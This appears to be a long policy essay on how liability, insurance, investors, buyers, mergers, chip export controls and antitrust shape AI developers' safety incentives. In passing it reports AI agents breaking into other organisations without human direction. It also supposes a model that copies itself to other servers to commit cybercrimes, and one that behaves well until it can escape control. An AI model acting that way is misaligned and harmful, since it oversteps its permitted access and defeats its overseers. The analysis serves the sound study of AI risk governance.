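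Both rules are slow because a lawsuit can take years. By the time a court reaches a verdict on one model, its developer may have built several successors, so liability has to work mainly through what managers expect courts to decide.

The evidence that liability makes companies more careful is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews research on ordinary products and finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on their safety. One reason is that buyers already avoid products they know to be dangerous. Liability should matter more when a product harms people other than its customers, because they can't respond by refusing to buy it.

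### Finding the responsible company

A victim has to show that a particular developer's model caused the loss. If OpenAI had not identified its own models as the source of the July break-in, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

Even when everyone knows which model caused the harm, several companies may have contributed. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its payment system, an employee gives it a vague instruction, and it sends money to the wrong accounts. The developer trained the model, the bank set its permissions and the employee gave the order, so each can blame the others. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, to trace the harm through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, the conditions of its deployment, the user's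 instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. In his view, a developer may still be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it could not predict the particular output.

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier for victims to hold developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties, and would also allow strict liability claims. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a court could infer a defect from the circumstances if the harm is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. The victim would then not need to find the fault inside the model. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive customers' rights.

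A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would let a victim collect full damages from either the developer or the company using its model if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). This protects victims when one of the two is bankrupt, but a developer may have to pay for a customer's mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties in particular to sue developers.

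Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in 2025 with her RISE Act, which would shield developers from lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). That trade looks worse now, because state and European laws already require developers to publish some of this information without shielding them in return.

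The draft SAFE AI Act has the liability clause that best fits the incidents of 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as an "ambitious liability regime" that holds developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The clause seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, a third party, because OpenAI's agents acted without human direction. A criminal who orders a model to attack a hospital is a different case, because the user intended the attack. The clause would help victims most if they did not also have to prove that the developer was careless.

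### When the harm is larger than the company

Even with strict liability and perfect evidence, a developer would not take the full cost of a catastrophe into account. A 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $100 billion. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than the company's value, so their own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If a $30 billion precaution would remove the danger, society would benefit from it, but the owners would be at least $20 billion worse off.

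Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it might do. The term usually describes small firms, but a large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. In the example, that valuation would raise its owners' maximum expected loss to $13 billion, which is still only 13% of the expected harm.

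Victims would collect much less than the company's market value, because the share price would collapse after the disaster. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that before the flotation Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. If it went bankrupt, its victims might have to share whatever was left with its suppliers. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, there might be no working court to hear the case.

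There is good evidence from other industries that this limit affects behaviour. Trout cites research on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling in Texas. When the state required drillers to have insurance or similar guarantees, small firms' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

### Punitive damages for near misses

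The American law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a disaster too large to compensate.

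Suppose a developer runs hacking tests with weak isolation. Each test has a 1% chance of a break-in that costs another company $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The catastrophic risk of one test is $10 trillion divided by a million, or $10 million.
2. A break-in happens once in 100 tests on average, so each break-in stands for 100 tests' worth of catastrophic risk.
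3. The court therefore adds $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation.

A large developer can pay $1 billion but not a $10 trillion claim, so only the smaller amount is a real threat. Better isolation saves the developer money even if the catastrophe never happens.

The proposal faces two legal obstacles in the United States. First, courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition, which legislators could do. Second, the Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be acceptable, and the example needs 100 times. Larger awards might still be allowed, because courts have sometimes taken account of harm that could have happened but didn't.

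A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it thought the catastrophe ten times as likely, the award would be $10 billion. Weil's supporters can answer that charging nothing for the risk also relies on an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

The objection about secrecy seems more serious. A developer that expected to pay $1 billion for admitting a near miss might delete records or discourage staff from investigating. The award could be smaller for companies that report promptly and larger for those that hide an accident, but reducing the award for honest companies also weakens the deterrent. Some dangers may also produce no near misses. If a model behaved well until it was able to escape, there would be no earlier accident for a court to act on.

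### When insurers make their customers safer

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this "moral hazard". Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer does enough to prevent accidents that it outweighs this effect.

Suppose a developer must insure itself against $50 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of causing it each year. A premium that just covers the risk is $500 million a year. If better security halves the chance and the insurer can confirm this, the premium falls to $250 million, and the developer saves money that year whether or not there is an accident. If the insurer can't tell good security from bad, it charges every developer the same, and better security doesn't lower the premium.

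Insurers can also inspect a customer's safeguards, make it pay the first part of any loss, refuse to cover it until it follows a safety code, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. They may fund research that no single customer would pay for. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars survive a crash.

But insurers don't always use these tools. Trout and Trout's critics both point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer can also save money by helping a customer avoid blame for an accident, which doesn't prevent future accidents.

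Trout concludes that insurers can improve safety most when accidents are rare, very large and harm outsiders. Customers don't punish companies much for such accidents, and optimistic founders tend to underestimate them. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The example predates the attack on Hugging Face, which it resembles in several ways. Insurance covers only harm the developer didn't intend, though, so it would do nothing about a company that meant to cause harm.

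Those are also the risks that insurers usually exclude. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 6% of the losses from a $5 billion accident.

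Trout therefore wants governments to make insurance compulsory, but only for catastrophes. He thinks the best insurer would be a single specialised one covering a few major developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to check their safeguards. He would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive mostly moves money within one business. America's nuclear operators already share the cost of one another's accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion.

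A mutual for AI would be harder to run. Its members are racing each other and would not want rivals to see their unreleased models, so its inspectors would have to keep each member's secrets from the mutual's other owners. The insurer would also have almost no past accidents from which to calculate premiums. No insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so insurance can't close the gap in the earlier example. It could make developers take a $50 billion accident more seriously, and many of the precautions against such an accident would also help against a larger one. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an obvious interest in the idea but did not fund his research.

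### How customers' losses reach the developer

Most of a developer's customers will never sue it, but they can refuse to pay as much for an unsafe model. Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies, which all use one developer's AI, shows how much of that pressure reaches the developer. Events happen in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each business bargains with the developer over a fee.
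3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Suppose ten agencies use the model for a flat subscription, and a safer version would be worth $1 million to each. If the developer can bargain for 40% of the benefit, it earns $4 million more, so it will spend up to that much on an improvement worth $10 million to its customers. The agencies would gain by jointly offering it more money, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that the developer earns more and invests more under flat subscriptions than when it charges per unit of text, because per-unit charges make the agencies use the model less.

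When the developer improves safety, the agencies spend less on their own safety training, but never by enough to reduce the total. With enough agencies, the developer's work can replace theirs completely, because one improvement serves all of them.

Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety, but it also cuts the profits that fund this spending, so a more competitive market can be either safer or less safe.

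A government can raise safety by fining companies for accidents or by subsidising safety work. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, doubling the amount of safety training data halves the number of accidents. If fines then double the cost of an accident, companies use 41% more safety data and have 29% fewer accidents. A subsidy that halves the cost of the data has the same effect on both. Fines reduce the companies' profits and may discourage them from using AI. Subsidies raise profits but need public money, some of which the government could recover by taxing the industry.

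A subsidy also has to go to the right company. While the agencies still do some safety training themselves, paying the developer to do more doesn't raise the total, because the agencies cut back by the same amount. The subsidy therefore has to go to the agencies until they stop doing safety training, and to the developer after that.

Subsidies could also correct a problem that Trout describes, in which each developer does too little safety research because much of the benefit goes to rivals who copy the results. But Tsoy's main model has only one developer. When developers race, as in Gan's model, they respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of the gain.

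Tsoy assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly. The main results leave out catastrophic risks and the harm that accidents do to the agencies' customers and to strangers.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can push a developer to be more careful, because they lose money if it causes a disaster, or less careful, because they want it to keep up with its rivals.

Anthropic says in a draft of its IPO filing that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay at the frontier. It also says that the financial return on its safety work is unclear. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

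According to thezvi's reading of the public filing, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company also expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. Yet Anthropic announced its six-week delay soon after it went public, without a common rule. Its shares rose that day, which does not support the idea that investors will punish every pause.

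Anthropic's founders also have some protection from impatient shareholders. According to thezvi, a special class of share lets them largely run the company indefinitely. With the staff's agreement, the founders can even overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission. But shareholders can still sell, and the founders can't ignore a falling share price because it would make it harder to raise money for computing and reduce the value of employees' shares.

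The filing also gives investors a reason to want more safety. Its 335 pages include 93 on risks, such as lawsuits over harm from Anthropic's models (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim nobody warned them, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is.

Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A fund that owns shares in Google, Meta and Anthropic would lose on all three after such an accident. It gains little when one of them overtakes another, so it has a better reason than any single company to support a rule that applies to all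 of them.

### The Pentagon as a customer

A large buyer can demand safeguards that the law does not require. It might refuse to buy a model until an outside evaluator has tested it, or make the developer report accidents. But a buyer can also demand fewer restrictions, as the US military did in early 2026.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. Amodei argued that existing AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatened democratic freedoms. Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected in principle to letting a private company decide what the armed forces could do.

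The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

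The government and Anthropic each had a reasonable case. In a democracy, elected governments decide how to use the armed forces, and a supplier that can switch off a military system in a crisis has power that voters did not give it. But a company can normally choose what it sells and on what terms, and the government could have bought from someone else without trying to drive away Anthropic's other customers.

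Anthropic could afford to lose this buyer. Its military contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.5% of its likely revenue for 2026, and its sales kept growing. A developer that got most of its income from the government could hardly have refused. Even Anthropic had reason to worry about the next disagreement, because the government can also regulate developers, as it did in June when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

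## Deciding how many developers there are, and which

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic threatened one company's sales but did not change which companies were competing. Governments can change that by allowing or blocking mergers, combining several developers into one project, setting up a public developer, or deciding who may buy the chips that frontier training needs. These choices are hard to undo, so it matters whether having fewer developers would be safer and whether officials can tell which ones to keep.

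### Why more firms can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve its chance of being first, while those put into safety make a catastrophe less likely but delay its AGI.

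If the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share of them on speed. Spending on safety only delays a firm with no rivals, but it may cause a firm with four rivals to lose the race. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In Gan's model, risk also rises with the number of developers.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a working AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 500. With two firms, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, but competition among five raises it to 20%.

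| Result for one firm | Two firms, 5% risk | Five firms, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It wins the race | 95 − 25 = 70 | 80 − 100 = −20 |
| Another firm wins | −25 | −100 |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 | 0 |

With five firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Each firm still stays in the race, because its one-in-five chance of winning gives it an expected payoff of −84, compared with −90 if it drops out and the risk only falls to 18%. In this example, the winner breaks even at a risk of about 17%. The critical number of firms is the number at which competition pushes the risk above that level.

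Dziuda gives the same reasoning in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for common rules because these would relieve the pressure to cut safety. If so, a company can have a selfish reason to want regulation other than shutting out competitors, the motive David Sacks alleges.

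*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or postpone. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms rush towards an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that a high enough risk makes constant racing irrational. The two firms in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors' model decide only once. The bleaker result may therefore not hold if developers can see one another slow down.

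### Mergers, budgets, promises and public rivals

Mergers could bring an industry back below the critical number of firms. But the result assumes that firms divide a fixed amount of resources. A merged company might attract more investment than the separate firms did, and in the model more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner.

The effect of firms' resources on safety depends on how crowded the race is. When the number of firms is below a critical level, those with more resources build safer AGI, because they have enough for both speed and safety. Above that level, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing would therefore make a crowded race safer. In a race between a few firms, it would delay AGI but make a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrived. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

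This advice is hard to apply because nobody has measured the critical number. It depends on how much developers expect to gain from winning and how much they fear a catastrophe. Three, the number of leading American companies, could be above or below it.

Promises can also help. If one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, though in Gan's model they do so only if the prize for winning is large enough. OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI before it did, though OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified.

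Developers could also make a promise, known as a windfall clause, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that such a promise can benefit both firms and society even when the race is well under way, and that firms would still want to keep it after learning more about their rivals. It could help by making defeat less painful. If sharing the profits halved the enmity in the first example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

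A public developer adds another competitor, but it can still make the race safer if it is more careful than the others. In the five-firm example, a private firm's payoff is on average −100 if it loses to another private firm, −20 if it wins, and −10 if it loses to a public developer with a 2% risk. With such a public developer in the race, a private firm would have a reason to slow down and let it win.

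This works only if the public developer has a real chance of competing. The Harris School article says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, but the leading developers are all companies. To keep up with them, a government might have to match the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. It would also have to keep the project careful when politicians wanted it to go faster.

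### One Western project

A government could go further and combine the leading developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note described as rough, examines what this would change.

The clearest benefit is that Western companies would stop racing each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. The project could also pool the companies' chips. If pooling them lengthened the American lead over China from six months to nine, the project could spend the extra three months on safety and still be six months ahead.

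But China might respond by combining its own developers or trying to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A large project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause later, even with a comfortable lead.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it employed more people and used more buildings than the separate companies would have, spies would also have more ways in.

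Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should create such a project, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

- Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in training computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability.
- Staff and leaders can both call an emergency pause, and the project needs a convincing safety case before each new stage.
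- A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to refuse new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems.
- Internal auditors examine how the project handles risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Researchers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips.
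- A plan for automated research limits what AI systems may do and requires more oversight as they speed the work up.

Her most detailed proposals are about reporting bad news. Reporting thresholds should be well below the level at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to react. Worried staff should have a representative who can argue for them without revealing their names, in a process that has to resolve the dispute. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A fast channel would not have been enough at OpenAI before the July break-in, because managers who knew of a related fault did not understand its significance.

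These safeguards would make a single project less dangerous, but most of them would also work in separate companies, so they are not a reason to merge. They also have to keep working once the project is very powerful, and Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring them then.

An international project that included China could end the race between China and the United States. But its members would have to trust each other with the results, and each could secretly run its own project. The international project would first need the verification methods that Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

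### Several regulated developers

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the skills to notice each other's malpractice and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives the public access, while a single project could keep its best models for itself. A small group might even use such a project to seize control of the country. A government could write rules to prevent these problems, but it could also cancel them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

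Staff would also have fewer choices if there were only one project. John Schulman was able to move to Anthropic when he left OpenAI, but a researcher who resigned from the only project could not take the same work to a more careful employer. The project's managers would therefore have less reason to worry about losing people.

Several developers can also try different approaches to safety. If one company's method of monitoring its models fails, another's may still work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate research teams inside a central project for a similar reason, but those teams would share leaders and a deadline.

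A government can stop companies racing without merging them. In Gan's model, a common rule for three developers lowers the risk far more than reducing their number to two. A government could also help companies with security, or require them to meet a high security standard at their own expense.

This argument relies on a common rule that doesn't exist yet. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western developers. Two years later, having several developers still means roughly the present race. It also means that a regulator has to inspect every company, and that spies can steal from the least secure one.

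A merger would be much harder to reverse than a common rule, which is a good reason to try the rule first. The companies would have combined their staff and secrets, and any company that officials later split off would have to rebuild its own. The case for a single project would be stronger if Congress could not pass a rule or companies found ways around it.

### Choosing developers through chips

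A government can also keep a developer out of the race by denying it chips, because a company that can't get enough AI chips will struggle to train a frontier model. Nvidia is the largest maker of these chips, and the United States bans sales of its newest ones, called Blackwell, to China. The United States can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, a list of firms that American suppliers may not serve without a licence (Singh, *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*). Officials can more discreetly notify a seller, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

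These export controls select developers by country rather than by how careful they are. A reckless American company can buy Blackwell chips that a careful Chinese company can't. In principle, a government could require any developer to pass a safety inspection before making a large purchase of chips. The requirement would have to cover data centres as well, because a developer can rent chips that it isn't allowed to own.

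Even a ban by country is hard to enforce, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows. US officials suspect it of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. The dates come from Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* and a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025).

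| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US officials start investigating Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company |
| August 2025 | Nvidia asks the investigators for a meeting, according to a Commerce Department official |
| October 2025 | Cotton asks the department to investigate Megaspeed |
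| November 2026 | The US government blacklists Megaspeed |

For 17 months, then, Nvidia's own decision was the main barrier to Megaspeed getting its new chips. Singh cites a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department had held back efforts to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

Cotton's letter, which relies on press reports, describes billions of dollars' worth of chips going to Megaspeed, nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024. It mentions almost empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion of restricted chips had been sold to China within three months in 2025. That sum is a small part of the market but more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, so smuggling on this scale could allow a developer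 to keep competing.

### What Nvidia told Congress

In May 2025, the month investigators asked for the sales records, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes this and a later assurance that the company had sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion.

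Leaders of two House committees questioned him for almost 12 hours on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), he said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Nvidia also points out that it blocked Megaspeed even though the government had neither listed the company nor sent an "is informed" letter.

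Lawmakers disagreed at first about how much Huang had conceded. Gioino quotes a statement in which Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks said Huang had spoken of American chips, not specifically Nvidia's. Two days later, Huang acknowledged at a public Senate hearing that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

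Jensen Huang answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" 260 times in the House transcript, by the committees' count. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it.

Nvidia may have looked for diversion and missed it. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that a customer with sophisticated methods could have got round the company's checks. Sampling also misses a lot. If one of 200 data centres has sent its chips to China, an inspector who visits 20 at random has only a 10% chance of choosing that one. But Nvidia earns money from every sale, so it has less reason than the government to search hard.

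The government's role is also unclear. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asks why the government let Huang put national security at risk. Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed case, though Outlook India notes that no inquiry has established improper influence by the company.

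American export controls in late 2026 therefore leak, but they probably still hold China back. China's small share of the world's AI computing power suggests this, although American companies' greater spending explains part of the gap. Washington has also loosened the controls itself, allowing Nvidia in late 2025 to sell its H200 chips, an older but still powerful type, to some Chinese customers. After the interview, the committee chairmen urged Congress to pass a new export control law before the end of the year.

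### Can a government recognise a careful developer?

To grant chips, permits or a place in a national project to the most careful developers, officials need a way to compare how careful developers are. They can use several kinds of record, but developers can make each kind look better without becoming safer.

| Record | What officials could learn | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | How often its controls fail and how quickly it responds | Monitor less, report late, define "incident" narrowly |
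| Disclosures | Which tests it runs and what it has promised | Publish long documents with vague promises |
| Safety spending | What share of staff and computing goes to safety | Count work that mainly improves the product |
| Delays and withheld models | Whether it will give up income for safety | Withhold a model that it was about to replace |

Incident counts can make a less safe developer look safer than its rivals. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects nine, while another has 20 and detects six. The second looks safer because it monitors less. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models that broke into other organisations, so officials would learn more by comparing how the companies found, handled and disclosed the break-ins than by counting them.

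Spending is also hard to compare because, as Trout points out, safety work is difficult to separate from work on product quality. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. He thinks companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which brings in no customers, so officials would need separate figures for that research. The figure Anthropic gave investors covers a single week in July, so it is little evidence of spending during the rest of the year, or of what the work achieved.

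Delays are more convincing because they cost money. But a company with a stronger model in reserve can delay a release without losing much, and a company that is far behind gives up little by promising not to release dangerous models.

Surprise tests of alarms would be harder to game, and so would checks of public risk reports against the private versions. Officials could also reward prompt reporting, so that a company doesn't lose its chips by admitting a near miss. Even then, officials would find it easier to exclude a developer that fails basic checks than to rank several that pass.

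A company's good record may also be a poor guide to its later behavior. Developers may take less care when a rival gets close, and Anthropic gave its competitors' conduct as a reason for dropping its pledge to stop training. If officials chose two careful companies and left them in a close race, both might become less careful.

Officials might also choose developers for political reasons. Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the White House had asked for the donation, according to WXXI News. Infokava reports that Representative Ro Khanna said the donation came while the administration was reviewing its chip export policy, but Huang said the two were unconnected. A government that chose among AI developers would face similar suspicions with every decision, unless it published its criteria and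 let rejected developers appeal.

### When competitors agree to slow down

The existing developers could all stay in the field and agree to go slower, but competition law might forbid the agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. For other kinds, they weigh the good and bad effects. They would probably do this for agreements to share safety research or adopt the same tests. An agreement to hold back better models for six months looks more like limiting output, so courts might condemn it without considering its benefits.

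Safety would be a weak antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that nobody may defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that said racing to build AI is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

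Competition law is strict partly because competitors can also agree to be less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement between AI developers on how much testing is sufficient could similarly reduce safety if it discouraged any of them from testing more.

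Companies may still slow down separately. American law does not normally punish a firm for copying a rival's public conduct if the two have not agreed on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms don't need a contract, since each slows down because it expects the other to do so. If one firm is ahead, it eventually waits for the other to catch up, so customers would keep two suppliers. In practice, though, executives who discussed their plans in private could give a court evidence of a secret agreement.

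They can also ask the government for help. The law protects companies that jointly lobby for regulation, even if the regulation would limit competition. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, although customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. If Congress itself set a speed limit, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

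## When the rules bind only some developers

The main objection to regulating frontier AI in one country is that if American developers have to slow down, developers elsewhere may keep going and take the lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing development because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum make the same case in clips played on a Brookings podcast.

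Displacement makes AI development more dangerous if four conditions all hold:

1. A developer outside the rule is close enough behind to overtake.
2. It does not slow down when the leader does.
3. It can keep advancing without the leader's models and discoveries.
4. It is less careful than the developer it overtakes.

Which developers a rule binds depends on who made it. A company's promise binds only that company. An American law binds every American company and can set conditions for foreign models sold in the United States, as the AI Act does in Europe, but it can hardly control what a Chinese company does in its own laboratory.

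The objection is weak against rules that take little time or money. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) guesses that a developer might spend $25 million a year on the safety tests lawmakers were then proposing, and at least $25 billion on training its next large model. On those figures, testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. Staff at AI companies told the blog that the larger burden would be complexity and personnel. The objection is stronger against speed limits, which are meant to slow developers down.

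### How close the rivals are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI measurements cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months and puts the true gap at about nine. Amodei similarly estimates that American companies are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead.

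Open-weight models may be closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months that December. Both figures are a year old, and they compare open-weight models with closed ones regardless of where their developers are based.

A follower can also compete without matching the best model. Kumari cites data from the measurement company Larridin showing that some Chinese models could do about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. The American models were still better at the hardest tasks, which probably matter most for building the next generation of AI.

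An American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). An American law would remove this disadvantage against domestic rivals by binding them too.

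### How long a lead lasts

Amodei wants a law that would keep each new frontier model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many of these waits a leader could go through before a rival the law doesn't cover catches up. It assumes that each wait lasts 75 days, the rival keeps working at the same pace, and a month has 30 days.

| Lead at the start | Progress during the wait | Lead lost per generation | Waits the lead can cover | Lead left after them |
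|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 75 days | 1 | 45 days |
| 4 months | Half continues | 37.5 days | 3 | 7.5 days |
| 9 months | None | 75 days | 3 | 45 days |
| 9 months | Half continues | 37.5 days | 7 | 7.5 days |

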